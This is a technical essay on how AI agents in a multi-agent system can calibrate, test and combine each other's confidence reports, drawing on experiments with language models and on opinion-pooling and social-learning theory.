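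For these reasons, a curve fitted to first answers is unreliable in later rounds. Lin and Hooi fitted their curves to first-round answers and applied them throughout the debate. Their debates still became more accurate, so the scores were useful, but a score of 0.9 probably indicated a lower chance of being right in the third round than in the first. A designer who wants to use late reports should fit a separate curve to late answers. It is simpler to record each agent's initial confidence and translate that.

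### A test with an invented adviser

How B responds to other agents matters as much as its calibration, because B's later reports mix its own evidence with what it has heard from them. The same is true of A, because an accurate translation of B's report won't help A much if A overreacts to advice.

A designer can measure this by inventing an adviser:

1. Ask the agent a question on its own and record its confidence.
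2. In a new session, ask again and add an adviser's answer. State how accurate the adviser has been (say 60%, 70% or 80%) and how confident it is this time (say 0.6, 0.8 or 0.99), and vary the two independently.
3. Have the adviser agree with the agent's first answer in some trials and oppose it in others. In a few, include no advice.
4. Run every trial twice, once with the agent's first answer visible and once with it hidden.
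5. Find the weights that best fit the results:

new log-odds = drift + (own weight × own log-odds) + (adviser weight × adviser's log-odds).

The adviser's log-odds are positive when it agrees and negative when it opposes. For an ideal Bayesian reasoner whose errors are independent of the adviser's, both weights are 1 and the drift is 0. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) proves this for judges with known accuracy and independent errors. A judge with accuracy a adds log(a / (1 − a)) when it supports the claim and subtracts it when it opposes the claim. For an adviser that is right 70% of the time, this amount is 0.85, so, like the equally reliable instrument considered earlier, it should move A from 0.8 up to 0.90 or down to 0.63. An adviser that is right half the time should not move A at all.

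It is best to fit separate adviser weights for agreement and opposition, since nothing guarantees that they are equal.

An experiment can also vary the adviser's stated confidence while the prompt makes clear that the adviser is right 70% of the time however sure it sounds. The stated confidence should then have no effect on the agent. Any effect it does have shows how far a confident tone alone can move the agent, which an adviser could exploit by deliberately overstating its confidence.

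The adviser's answers don't have to be true, so this test needs far less confirmed data than a calibration curve. But the agent's own confidence needs recalibrating first. Suppose its raw confidence is 0.99 but it is right only 80% of the time at that level. When a 70% adviser opposes it, its confidence should fall to 0.63. Someone who took the 0.99 literally would expect 0.98 and mistake a correct response for a large overreaction.

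If the model's weights are public, a designer can read its confidence from the probabilities it gives to "Yes" and "No". *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) describes a method that adds up the probabilities of several versions of each word, such as the word followed by a full stop. These versions overlap, so the sums are not true probabilities, and the method uses them as relative scores.

### Models overreact to opposition and cling to answers they can see

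Kumaran and colleagues ran a test of this kind on Gemma 3 12B. They asked it to choose between two latitudes for a city, then showed it an answer from an invented language model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. That answer was the same as Gemma's, the opposite, or blanked out. Gemma could see its own first answer in half of the conditions, and in the other half they replaced it with "xx". There were 36 conditions, with 2,000 questions in each.

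When Gemma's first answer was hidden and the adviser opposed it, Gemma changed its confidence by 2.58 times the Bayesian amount. When the adviser agreed, the ratio was 1.095, close to the correct value of 1. For an agent at 0.8 confidence whose adviser is right 70% of the time, opposition should lower confidence to 0.63, but a change 2.58 times as large would lower it to 0.37 and make the agent switch answers. Agreement should raise confidence to 0.90, and a change 1.095 times as large would raise it to 0.91.

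A Bayesian agent keeps its answer whenever its own confidence is higher than the adviser's accuracy. Gemma needed much more confidence than that. With an adviser that was right 70% of the time, it needed a confidence of 0.96 before it kept its answer more often than not. It still needed 0.77 with an adviser whose advice was worthless because it was right only 50% of the time.

Seeing its own first answer had the opposite effect, raising Gemma's confidence in that answer by about 0.21 even though it added no new information. When given opposing advice, Gemma changed its answer in 85.0% of trials if its first answer was hidden and 39.2% if it was visible. Gemma never changed a visible answer when the adviser agreed or gave no answer.

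The table shows how far Gemma's final confidence in its first answer was above or below the Bayesian value, on average.

| Adviser's answer | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Same | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| Opposite | −0.30 | +0.09 |

Two large errors in opposite directions produced the respectable-looking figure at the bottom right. Kumaran and colleagues found that, after allowing for the boost Gemma got from seeing its own answer, it moved about twice as far as it should have when the adviser opposed it. The boost more than made up for this excess. A designer can't rely on these errors cancelling out in another setting, where the adviser might be more accurate or the questions harder.

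Gemma was rereading the question, not just copying the answer it could see. The researchers tested this with an easy task, deciding which of two numbers was even, and in some trials replaced Gemma's correct answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the displayed answer 74.5% of the time when that answer was wrong and 8.8% of the time when it was Gemma's own.

GPT-4o showed both patterns. OpenAI's o1-preview also held on to answers it could see, but without access to its probabilities, the researchers could not compare its updates with the Bayesian ones. A small DeepSeek model didn't follow the advice at all.

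The Bayesian calculation treated the adviser's errors as independent of the model's, but the prompt told the model that the adviser had been trained on exactly the same dataset. If their errors overlap, agreement is weaker evidence than the calculation assumes, and Gemma may have overreacted to it by more than 1.095 suggests.

### What else moves a model toward a peer

In *Herd Behavior*, Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025) studied peers whose accuracy was unknown. They gave GPT-4o-mini multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, three factual and three about opinions or social situations. For each question, they ranked the options from most to least likely according to the model, then chose the peer's answer from that ranking.

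When the peer named the model's own first choice, the model changed its answer 3% of the time. It changed 48% of the time when the peer named the model's second choice and 29% when the peer named its last. It was also more likely to change when its confidence was low. Both patterns are sensible, since an agent should need less evidence to switch to an option it already partly believes. Four other OpenAI models, including GPT-4.1, also changed more often for the second choice than for the last.

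The 29% is harder to defend. Suppose a question has four options, and the model gives 0.80 to its first choice and 0.01 to its last. If a peer is right 80% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over the wrong options, it is 12 times as likely to name the last option when that option is correct as when the first is correct. After the peer names the last option, the model should therefore still prefer its first choice by more than six to one. But Cho and colleagues didn't state how accurate the peer was, so we can't tell from the flip rate alone whether the model moved too far. Nor can we tell from the drop in accuracy they found after a peer named the second choice, because they chose the peer's answers without regard to the truth.

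When these agents revised their answers, they saw the question and the peer's reply but not their own first answer. That matches the condition in which Gemma changed its answers most easily. Flip rates also vary with the setup. In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, the same GPT-4o-mini reversed between 3.4% and 18.4% of its answers on 1,986 items, depending on the condition.

The model responded to several things that should have mattered little or not at all. With several peers, it changed its answer more often when the prompt listed those who disagreed before those who agreed. On factual questions, it changed its answer 30% of the time when peers gave reasons and 21% or 22% of the time when they did not. Good reasons may deserve that extra weight, but reasons also made the model less sensitive to how many peers were on each side. The correlation between the balance of opinion and the model's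 decision to change was 0.37 when the prompt gave percentages and 0.07 when peers gave reasons.

A peer's credentials had some influence on whether the model changed its answer. Averaged over the benchmarks, the model changed its answer 51% of the time when the peer had a graduate degree and 46% of the time when the peer had a high school diploma. On a set of very hard science questions, it did so 72% of the time when the peer was an expert in the right field and 46% of the time when the peer was an expert in another field.

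Instructions had almost no effect on how often agents changed their answers. In groups of five agents answering difficult general-knowledge questions, 55% of answers changed whether the prompt was neutral, told agents to be agreeable or told them to be stubborn. Du and colleagues changed behavior more successfully with prompts, so wording may matter, but a designer can't count on a line such as "don't give in too easily" to correct how an agent weighs its own view against another's. It is safer to do the arithmetic in code. The program can collect A's initial confidence and B's, recalibrate both and calculate the result.

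These experiments don't cover the case of A and B, where both agents blame the software change but B is less sure. In both experiments, the peer gave either the same answer or a different one and never stated its confidence. A model might treat B's 0.7 as agreement and become more confident, or treat it as criticism and lose far too much confidence. The test with an invented adviser would show which, because it includes advisers that agree with only 0.6 confidence. The researchers also tested only models from before 2026, so anyone using a newer one has to measure again how it weighs advice, preferably on the kind of question it will handle.

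### Working back to what B thought on its own

Once A knows how B responds to advice, it can remove its own influence from B's report. Suppose A told B its estimate of 0.8 before B reported 0.7, and tests had measured B's own weight as 1, its adviser weight as 0.9 and its drift as 0. B's report has log-odds of 0.85, and A's estimate contributed 0.9 × 1.39, or 1.25. Subtracting that contribution leaves −0.40, so B's own estimate was a probability of 0.40.

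So B's own evidence pointed slightly away from the software change, and the 0.7 mostly reflected A's own opinion. If B started from even odds and its evidence is independent of A's, A should multiply its odds of 4 by 0.67, which lowers its confidence to 0.73. If A had treated the 0.7 as fresh evidence, it would have raised its confidence to 0.90.

The result depends heavily on the measured weight. With an adviser weight of 0.5, the same report would imply that B had started at 0.54, and A should then become slightly more confident. A also has to subtract any drift, which Pitre and colleagues' figures suggest is often positive. A can avoid this calculation by asking for B's confidence before revealing its own.

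## Choosing a formula for combining confidence

Assume that A's 0.8 and B's 0.7 are honest initial reports that A has already recalibrated. A still has to choose a formula to combine them. The table shows four, where p is A's credence and q is B's report. The last three give odds, which A then converts to a probability.

| Formula | Calculation | Result for 0.8 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear averaging | (p + q) / 2 | 0.75 |
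| Averaging log-odds | square root of (odds of p × odds of q) | 0.75 |
| Multiplication | odds of p × odds of q | 0.90 |
| Full Bayesian updating | prior odds × (probability of both reports if the claim is true / probability of both reports if it is false) | 0.90 with a prior of 0.5 and independent evidence |

The two averages give nearly the same result here, but they differ more when one report is close to 0 or 1. For reports of 0.99 and 0.5, linear averaging gives 0.75 and log-odds averaging gives 0.91. Both can use unequal weights that add up to 1. Statisticians also call log-odds averaging "geometric pooling" or "logarithmic pooling".

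Easwaran and colleagues call multiplication Upco, short for "updating on the credences of others", though George Boole had already published the formula in 1857. It matches the calculation above for two agents that both started from even odds and found independent evidence. *Updating on the evidence of others* describes the effect as adding the other agent's evidence to your own.

Easwaran and colleagues judge the simpler rules against full Bayesian updating, as Katie Steele, Richard Bradley and others had done before them. Such updating is very demanding, because A needs a probability for every report B might make in every situation. If there are two yes-or-no questions and B reports in multiples of 0.25, A has to assign probabilities to 140 combinations of facts and reports. With two other agents that report in multiples of 0.1, there are more than 300,000. Most designers will therefore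 want a simpler formula, and they need to know when it gives the Bayesian answer.

### What the agents started from and what they share

Suppose software changes cause only 20% of outages at this company, and A and B each report 0.4 for the latest one. Both kinds of averaging give 0.4. But each agent started at 0.2 and found evidence that raised its odds from 0.25 to 0.67, a factor of 2.67. If they found different, independent evidence, A should count both factors:

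0.25 × 2.67 × 2.67 = 1.78,

which is a probability of 0.64. The software change is now the likelier explanation, although neither agent thought so alone.

Multiplying the two reports directly gives 0.31, which is worse than averaging. Plain multiplication treats 0.5 as the report that carries no information, so each 0.4 counts as evidence against the change. Easwaran and colleagues call this neutral value the *break-even point*, and they move it when the agents share background knowledge. In their example, friends in Southern California are planning a day at the beach. They all know that it is sunny there 80% of the time, so a friend who reports 0.8 has told the others nothing new. For two agents, the corrected rule is

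new odds = (odds of p × odds of q) / prior odds.

With more agents, A divides by the prior odds once for each report after the first.

Now suppose A and B reached 0.4 by reading the same log correctly, and neither has seen anything else. The factor of 2.67 then comes from one piece of evidence and should count only once, so their combined confidence should be 0.4.

Agents often share some of their evidence. The same rule covers this if A replaces the prior odds with the odds that the shared evidence alone supports. For example, if the prior is again even, both agents might read a log that supports odds of 2. A also reads the deployment history, which doubles its odds to 4. B queries a database, which multiplies its odds by 1.17, to 2.33. Multiplying 4 by 2.33 counts the log twice, so A divides by 2 and gets odds of 4.67, or a probability of 0.82.

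A designer who chooses a formula is also making an assumption about how much evidence the agents share. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) similarly recommends log-odds averaging for opinions based on shared information and multiplication for opinions based on private information.

Agents can misread evidence, so two agents that independently read the same log still provide a check on each other's reading, as the diners did with their bill. Easwaran and colleagues handle such cases by first multiplying the agents' confidence in what the evidence supports, then working out the probability of the claim.

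Suppose A and B both report 0.7 after reading one log. Each is 75% sure that the log supports 0.8 and thinks that otherwise it supports 0.4. If each started undecided between the two readings and their errors are independent, their agreement makes the higher reading 90% likely. A's credence in the software change becomes

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.76.

Averaging would have left A's confidence at 0.70, and multiplying the two reports would have raised it to 0.84. A should never go above 0.8, no matter how many more agents read the log and agree, because the log can't support more than that.

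### Agreement and double counting

Neither kind of averaging can produce synergy, because an average always lies between the highest and lowest reports. If two people watch a horse race from different places and are each 0.8 confident that the same horse won, both averages are 0.8, while multiplication gives 0.94.

Dietrich and List use the term *unanimity preservation* for the requirement that a unanimous opinion should stand. This requirement seems compelling if the aim is to represent a group fairly, but they warn that it may be a problem if the aim is to reflect the evidence, as the two reports of 0.4 above illustrate.

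The difference between the formulas grows with the number of agents. Easwaran and colleagues consider jurors who are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, ten unanimous jurors provide as much evidence as 2,010 jurors split 1,010 to 1,000, because opposing votes cancel and leave a surplus of ten in both groups. Starting from an even prior, the odds are about a million to one in each case. Linear averaging gives 0.8 for the ten jurors and barely more than 0.5 for the 2,010.

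Multiplication is correct for independent jurors, but using it with language models is risky. If ten copies of one model all blamed the software change, multiplication would also give odds of a million to one, even though their errors are far from independent.

Agents' reports can also stop being independent when the agents talk to each other. Suppose A is at 0.8, and B and C have each reached 0.6 on independent evidence, all from an even prior. A should multiply its odds of 4 by 1.5 twice, once for each report, which gives odds of 9 and a credence of 0.90. If B and C compare notes first, each correctly moves to 0.69. If A then multiplies its odds by the odds from both new reports, it reaches 0.95, because it has counted B's and C's evidence twice each.

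A can correct this by using only one of the two reports, since each now contains everything B and C know, or by giving each report a weight of one half, which means taking the square root of its odds before multiplying. Both methods return A's confidence to 0.90. Weights can also roughly model agents with overlapping errors. If A thinks that five agents provide only as much evidence as three independent ones, it can give each a weight of 3/5. This only approximates the full Bayesian calculation, and Easwaran and colleagues leave open whether any simple formula handles such correlations in general.

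A weight above 1 is hard to justify for a calibrated agent. If A is at 0.5 and gives B's report of 0.8 a weight of 2, A moves to 0.94. A is then more confident in B's evidence than B is.

### New evidence and the order of updates

The formulas also differ in how they combine with updating on new evidence. Suppose A is 0.8 confident that the software change caused the outage, and B is 0.4 confident. They are about to see a test result that is four times as likely if the change caused the outage as if it didn't.

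With linear averaging, the same reports and test result give different answers depending on whether A and B average before or after seeing the result. If they average first, they get 0.6, which is odds of 1.5. The test result multiplies these odds by 4 to give 6, or a credence of 0.857. If they see the test result first, A's odds rise from 4 to 16 and B's rise from 0.67 to 2.67. These are credences of 0.941 and 0.727, which average to 0.834.

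| Formula | Combine, then see the result | Both see the result, then combine |
|---|---|---|
| Linear averaging | 0.857 | 0.834 |
| Averaging log-odds | 0.867 | 0.867 |
| Multiplication | 0.914 | 0.977 |

Log-odds averaging avoids the problem. The test result adds the same amount to both agents' log-odds, and so to their average, whether they average before or after seeing it. A rule with this property *commutes* with learning.

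Multiplication does worse than linear averaging here because it counts the new, shared test result twice. When both agents have seen the result, each report includes its factor of 4, so the product includes a factor of 16. If only A sees the result, A ends at 0.914 whether that happens before or after A hears from B. If both agents are known to have seen it, a program can divide the product by 4, which also gives 0.914.

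Agents exchange messages at unpredictable times, so an operator who replays the same outage can get a different answer because one message arrived late. This makes the system hard to test, even though a difference of 0.023 may not change what an engineer does.

The order in which A meets other agents can also affect its final confidence. Suppose A's confidence is 0.3, B's is 0.5 and C's is 0.8, and A takes a linear average with each agent it meets. A ends at 0.60 if it meets B first and at 0.53 if it meets C first. Averaging log-odds in steps has the same problem, giving 0.62 or 0.53. The philosopher Stewart Cohen proposes that people should keep averaging over everyone they have met, which requires them to remember how many opinions have already shaped their own. This is hard for people, but a program can store the initial reports and average them all at once. Multiplication gives 0.63 in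 either order, so A doesn't need to store the reports.

Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025), in *Jeffrey Pooling*, argue for multiplication on the grounds that the order in which someone learns other people's probabilities shouldn't affect her final beliefs. In their example, someone reads two newspaper columns about candidates in different races. After each column, she combines the columnist's probability with her own, then adjusts her related beliefs by *Jeffrey conditionalization*, which means she keeps her conditional probabilities (such as how likely the second candidate is to win if the first one does) and uses them to recalculate everything else.

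In their worked example, a reader assigns probability 0.3 to both candidates winning, 0.1 to only the first winning, 0.2 to only the second winning and 0.4 to neither winning. One columnist gives the first candidate a probability of 0.8, and another gives the second candidate 0.6. If the reader multiplies, she ends at 0.76 for the first candidate and 0.72 for the second, whichever column she reads first. If she instead averages her probability with each columnist's in turn, she ends at 0.59 for the second candidate when she reads the column about the first candidate first, and 0.63 when she reads the other column first.

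Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that only multiplication always gives the same result in both orders, among rules that meet four conditions:

- Raising one party's probability while the other stays at 0.5 raises the result.
- Two reports of 0.5 combine to 0.5.
- Small changes in a report never cause sudden jumps in the result.
- Swapping the two parties' figures makes no difference.

They accept that these conditions don't always hold. The last fails, for instance, when one party is better informed. For agents with good records, the condition about 0.5 is a more common problem. If software changes cause 20% of outages, a calibrated report of 0.5 is substantial evidence that a change caused this one, with a likelihood ratio of 4. Two independent reports of 0.5 should raise A's confidence to 0.80. The theorem is a good argument for multiplying evidence, but A has to divide out the prior before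 using the result.

### Why the list of causes matters

Multiplication extends easily to an outage with many possible causes. Agent A multiplies the two agents' probabilities for each cause, then divides each product by their sum so that the results add up to 1. If A gives three causes 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and B gives them 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the combined probabilities are 0.57, 0.26 and 0.17.

But the result depends on how the agents divide up the causes. Suppose engineers made two software changes on the day of the outage. A gives the first change 0.6, the second change 0.2 and a hardware fault 0.2. B can tell a software fault from a hardware fault but can't tell the two changes apart, so it reports 0.35, 0.35 and 0.3. A still gives software 0.8 in total, and B still gives it 0.7. Multiplying over three causes gives software a total of 0.82, whereas multiplying over two gives 0.90.

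The reason is that with three causes on the list, the break-even point for software (the figure a report without information would give) is two-thirds, so B's 0.7 counts as very weak evidence. Easwaran and colleagues advise using the coarser list when the other agent can only tell the coarser categories apart. Their example is the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who admitted that he couldn't tell a beech from an elm. A hiker who asks him about a distant tree should use his opinion on whether it is deciduous and rely on her own for the rest. Likewise, A should first combine the figures for software and hardware, then divide the 0.90 for software between the two changes in its own ratio of three to one, which gives 0.68 and 0.23.

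Linear averaging doesn't have this problem, because the average for "some software change" is 0.75 however many changes are on the list. Dietrich and List report a theorem by Aczél, Wagner and McConway that, with three or more possibilities, linear averaging is the only method that preserves unanimous opinions and makes the result for each claim depend only on the probabilities given to that claim. That second property makes linear averaging easy to calculate and protects it against a coordinator who tries to change the result by adding or removing items from the list.

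The theorem also implies that linear averaging must give an agent the same weight on every claim, which is inconvenient if a designer wants to give A more weight on software and B more weight on hardware. For example, if A alone sets the probability of software at 0.6 and B alone sets the probability of hardware at 0.5, the results add up to more than 1.

Linear averaging can also make events dependent when every agent thinks they are independent. Suppose two servers may have failed. Agent A gives each failure a probability of 1/3, agent B gives each 2/3, and both think the failures are independent. Averaging gives 1/2 for each failure and 5/18 for both, but if the failures were independent, the probability of both would be 1/4. If the agents then learn that the first server has failed, updating the averaged distribution gives a probability of 5/9 that the second has failed, instead of 1/2.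 Multiplying the agents' probabilities for each of the four possible outcomes and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives each outcome 1/4, which keeps the failures independent.

### When linear averaging is the right answer

Dietrich and List think linear averaging can be justified as a fair procedure, but not as a way to track the evidence. A panel of climate experts that has to publish one figure may reasonably average 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, because the average represents the panel and each expert can go on believing their own number. An agent trying to find out what caused an outage needs to track the evidence instead.

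In some cases, linear averaging gives the exact Bayesian answer. Heesen and van der Kolk (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Peer Disagreement*, describe a result by Jan-Willem Romeijn. If an agent's prior probabilities take a particular form, updating on another agent's opinion by Bayes' rule is the same as taking a weighted linear average, with weights that reflect how well each agent's opinions track the truth. Heesen and van der Kolk object that there seems to be no reason for an agent's priors to take that form.

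A faulty message queue would provide a reason. Suppose that half the time A receives B's report on this outage, and half the time it receives an old report on a different one. When the report is current, B knows everything A knows and more, so A should adopt it. When it is old, A should ignore it. If old and current reports have the same spread of values, the 0.7 gives A no clue which kind it has received. A should then move to

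0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.75.

The average is right here because A is unsure which of two figures to use. It is also right when one agent calculates a probability under each of two rival assumptions. Suppose A gets 0.9 if the server's clock was right and 0.3 if it was wrong. If A gives the clock a 0.8 chance of having been right, A's overall credence is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.78. The forum post *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* also recommends linear averaging for models with mutually exclusive assumptions.

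Linear averaging conflicts with Bayes' rule when A has two advisers and would adopt either one's figure if it heard only that one. Bradley treats this as a reason to reject linear averaging. Suppose Bayes' rule required A to average the two advisers' figures with positive weights. After hearing 0.8 from the first adviser, A would have to expect the second adviser's figure to be 0.8 on average, since otherwise A's credence at that point could not be 0.8. The same would have to hold for every other figure, and with the advisers' roles reversed. Both conditions can hold only if the advisers always give the same figure, so A would not need a formula to combine them.

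Easwaran and colleagues give an example of what an agent loses by averaging. Three agents share all their evidence and settle on a confidence of 0.7. Two of them then collect independent evidence, and each moves to 0.8. When the third learns this, she should move to 0.87, because she now has the evidence from both. No average of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8 can exceed 0.8.

### Extremizing

People who combine many forecasts often take an average and then push it away from 0.5, which they call *extremizing*. Suppose several forecasters each hold part of the evidence and start from even odds. Each is properly cautious given what they know, so the average is usually too cautious given what they know together. The usual method is to multiply the average log-odds by a number, d:

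new log-odds = d × average log-odds.

With two agents, d = 1 is plain log-odds averaging, which fits fully shared evidence, and d = 2 is multiplication of the odds, which fits fully independent evidence. Values in between cover partly shared evidence. For A and B, d = 1 gives 0.75 and d = 2 gives 0.90.

Past cases can show where in this range a pair of agents belongs. Elahi and colleagues fitted a multiplier to the sum of two models' log-odds. The median was 0.65, which is equivalent to d = 1.3 because the sum is twice the average. The pairs behaved as if they had much more evidence in common than not. Applying the multiplier didn't change which answers the system chose.

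Those models had already read each other's reasoning. Agents that report before talking may have less in common, so a designer should fit d to their own records instead of copying 1.3.

Pushing away from 0.5 is a mistake when the prior is somewhere else. With a prior of 0.2 and two independent reports of 0.4, extremizing with d = 2 lowers the average from 0.4 to 0.31, when it should rise to 0.64. A should push the average away from the prior:

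new log-odds = prior log-odds + d × (average log-odds − prior log-odds).

With d = 2, this gives 0.64. The plain formula works for forecasters only to the extent that their questions have a break-even point near 0.5.

Fitting one number is safer than fitting many. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* reports that linear averaging is the most common method in fields such as meteorology, economics and medical diagnosis, and that it often beats more sophisticated methods because they overfit past data. *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* recommends log-odds averaging, which did better than linear averaging and the median in two large evaluations. These findings are compatible, since log-odds averaging with equal weights has nothing to fit either. It is a sensible default for A when A has no records showing how much the agents' evidence overlaps,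 though its estimate will be too cautious if the evidence is independent.

The table matches formulas to situations, with the result in each case for A at 0.8 and B at 0.7.

| Situation | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence, prior of 0.5 | Multiply the odds | 0.90 |
| Independent evidence, another prior | Multiply the odds and divide by the prior odds | 0.97 if the prior is 0.2 |
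| Partly shared evidence, and A knows what the shared part supports | Multiply the odds and divide by the odds the shared part supports | 0.82 if it supports 0.67 |
| Overlap unknown, but the company has records of past cases | Average the log-odds and push away from the prior by a fitted amount | 0.81 if d is 1.3 and the prior is 0.5 |
| Same evidence, or overlap unknown and no records | Average the log-odds | 0.75 |
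| B knows everything A knows and more | Adopt B's report | 0.70 |
| Two figures that rest on rival assumptions | Linear average, weighted by the probability of each assumption | 0.75 if they are equally likely |
| A group has to publish a fair compromise | Linear average | 0.75 |

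## Updating when the other agent's rule is unknown

The formulas so far assume that B reported 0.7 before hearing from A, but often A will have spoken first. Suppose the prior is 0.5, the two agents' evidence is independent, and A stated 0.8 before B reported 0.7. How A should update depends on how B used the 0.8, if at all, and A doesn't know this.

| What B did with A's 0.8 | B's initial confidence | A's new credence |
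|---|---|---|
| Ignored it | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Averaged it with its own figure | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| Multiplied the odds | 0.37 | 0.70 |

In each row, A works out B's initial confidence, converts it to odds, and multiplies those odds by its own odds of 4. If B averaged, it started at 0.6, because 0.6 and 0.8 average to 0.7. That is odds of 1.5, so A moves to odds of 6. If B multiplied, its reported odds of 2.33 already include A's odds of 4. B's own evidence then had odds of 2.33 / 4 = 0.58, so it pointed away from the software change. A should then adopt the 0.7, because B has combined everything the two of them know.

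A doesn't have to bet on one row. It can weight each result by how probable the rule is:

A's credence = the sum, over all rules, of P(rule | B's report) × A's credence under that rule.

If the three rules are equally probable, the average is (0.90 + 0.86 + 0.70) / 3, or 0.82. A linear average is correct here because each figure assumes a different rule, and only one of them can be the rule the other agent uses.

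A should weight the rules by their probabilities after hearing B's report, which can differ from their probabilities beforehand. Suppose A initially gives each of the three rules a probability of one-third. Suppose also that B is calibrated, that its initial confidence is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and that it rounds its reports to the nearest tenth. If B averages its initial confidence with A's 0.8, the result always falls between 0.4 and 0.9, so B reports 0.7 fairly often. Given A's own evidence, the chance of hearing 0.7 is 12% if B ignores A, 22% if it averages and 9% if it multiplies. After the report, A should therefore give the rules probabilities of 28%, 51% and 21%, which makes A's credence 0.84.

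An engineer who undoes the change at a credence of 0.8 may not need to know more about B's rule. If ignoring and averaging are equally likely, A's credence stays above 0.8 unless A thinks there is more than a 44% chance that B multiplied.

Economists have studied the same problem in people. *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks* (Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri, 2022) reports two experiments testing a model in which everyone guesses whether something is true, sees their neighbors' guesses and guesses again. Some people are Bayesian, while others average their neighbors' last guesses and follow the majority. The Bayesians know that both kinds exist but not which neighbor is which, so they have to interpret each guess without knowing the rule behind it.

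### How small mistakes about others can grow

In the example, if A wrongly assumes that B ignored it, A at worst ends at 0.90 when it should be at 0.70. In a large group that keeps exchanging opinions, much smaller mistakes can do more damage.

In *Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning*, Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2020) consider a very large population of agents that want to learn some quantity, such as how safe a product is. Each agent gets one private signal at the start. In every later period, it chooses between two actions, meets a random other agent and sees what that agent chose. Choices depend on tastes as well as beliefs, so an agent has to know how tastes vary across the population to learn from a choice.

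If the agents are right about each other's rules, almost all of them eventually learn the truth. But Frick and colleagues prove that an arbitrarily small mistake about those rules can make almost all of them certain of something false. For any value of the quantity they are trying to learn, some mistake that small makes almost all of them certain of that value, whatever the truth is.

In a simplified version, thousands of agents want to know what share of a website's users an outage affects. The true share is 30%, and early evidence has led every agent to believe this. Each agent recommends undoing the software change if the share is above its own threshold, and the thresholds are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. However, 2% of agents always recommend undoing the change, and nobody knows this.

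When everyone believes 30%, the share of agents who recommend undoing the change is 2% + (98% × 30%), or 31.4%. The agents expected 30%, so they conclude that the outage affects 31.4% of users. A few more agents then recommend undoing the change, and the share rises to 32.8% in the next round. After 100 rounds, the agents believe that the outage affects 91% of users, though none of them has checked the servers again.

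A single agent that slightly misreads an instrument ends up with a belief that is only slightly off, because each reading still depends on the truth. Frick and colleagues say that learning in their population, by contrast, becomes "decoupled" from the truth, because agents rely more and more on other agents' behavior, which reflects the truth only through what those agents believe.

The result holds only if agents learn mostly from one another, since informative private signals in every period would keep pulling them back toward the truth. It also requires many possible answers. If the outage could affect only 30% or 60% of users, a reading of 31.4% would still fit 30% better, and no agent would change its belief. If every whole percentage were possible, belief would climb to about 75% before the steps became too small to reach the next value. Frick and colleagues prove that with any finite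 list of answers the group tolerates some error, but that amount shrinks to zero as the list grows.

This favors A and B, whose claim is either true or false, over agents that estimate quantities, such as how long a repair will take. Giving those agents a short list of ranges to choose from would make them less precise but harder to mislead.

Adding better-informed agents helps only if they know how tastes vary and exactly what fraction of the population is mistaken. They then learn the truth and, if the mistaken agents' error is small, keep those agents close to it. But if the better-informed agents are even slightly wrong about that fraction, the whole population can again become certain of a falsehood.

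### When a group tolerates mistakes

Bohren and Hauser (2021), in *Learning with Heterogeneous Misspecified Models*, reach a more reassuring conclusion in a different setting. An infinite sequence of agents tries to learn whether a claim is true. Each agent sees a private signal and all earlier agents' actions, then acts. The agents may differ in how they interpret signals and in what they believe about one another. Bohren and Hauser prove that everyone learns the truth if everyone's beliefs about the others are close enough to correct.

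The proof requires all agents to agree on which signals and actions favor the claim, even if they disagree about how strongly. Some agents must also act on their own evidence alone, and the others must believe that such agents exist. These agents are a source of new evidence however long the line gets, and the population in the outage example had no such source.

The group can still learn the truth when agents make quite large errors about each other's rules. In one of Bohren and Hauser's examples, 30% of agents act on their own evidence alone. The rest overestimate this share, so they mistake copied opinions for independent ones. If they estimate it at 40%, the group still learns the truth. If they estimate it above about 48%, the group may become certain of the wrong answer.

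Biased agents can also mislead unbiased ones. If many agents slant their evidence toward one answer and the unbiased agents don't know it, both kinds reach the same wrong conclusion. In an example with 10% independent agents, no amount of slant prevents learning when 80% of the population is unbiased. When only half is unbiased, the group still learns the truth if the biased agents read evenly balanced evidence as supporting about 0.75, but not if the slant is much stronger.

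Correcting for other agents' mistakes can backfire too. Bohren and Hauser consider three kinds of agent:

- **Level 1** uses only its own evidence.
- **Level 2** thinks that everyone else is level 1, so it treats every earlier action as an independent judgment.
- **Level 3** thinks that nearly everyone else is level 2, so it discounts what it sees to undo their double counting.

With probability one, level 2 and level 3 agents do not settle on the same answer. If most agents are level 1, the level 2 agents learn the truth and the level 3 agents become certain of the opposite. The level 3 agents do worse, despite their more sophisticated reasoning, because they correct for a mistake that few agents are making. A would make the same error if it subtracted its own influence from B's 0.7 when B had ignored A. It would settle at 0.70, although its evidence and B's together support 0.90.

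### When agents disagree about what a signal means

Two agents can share all their evidence and still disagree forever if they are unsure how to interpret it. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) examine this problem in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*. Their earlier working paper, *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World*, describes two people with different priors who watch the same endless sequence of signals about a claim. If both know for certain how likely each signal is when the claim is true and when it is false, standard results imply that their beliefs will merge. Acemoglu and colleagues show that even a vanishingly small amount of uncertainty about those likelihoods can leave a substantial gap between the two people's beliefs.

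Suppose a monitoring tool labels each error as coming from new code or old code. Agents A and B both start with a 0.5 probability that a software change caused an outage. Both expect about 70% "new code" labels if it did and about 30% if it didn't, but each leaves a 1% chance that the labels follow some other pattern. The share of "new code" labels then settles at 50%, which only some other pattern can explain. A thinks such a pattern would produce a 50% share three times as often if the change caused the outage as if it didn't, and B thinks the reverse. A therefore ends at 0.75 and B at 0.25.

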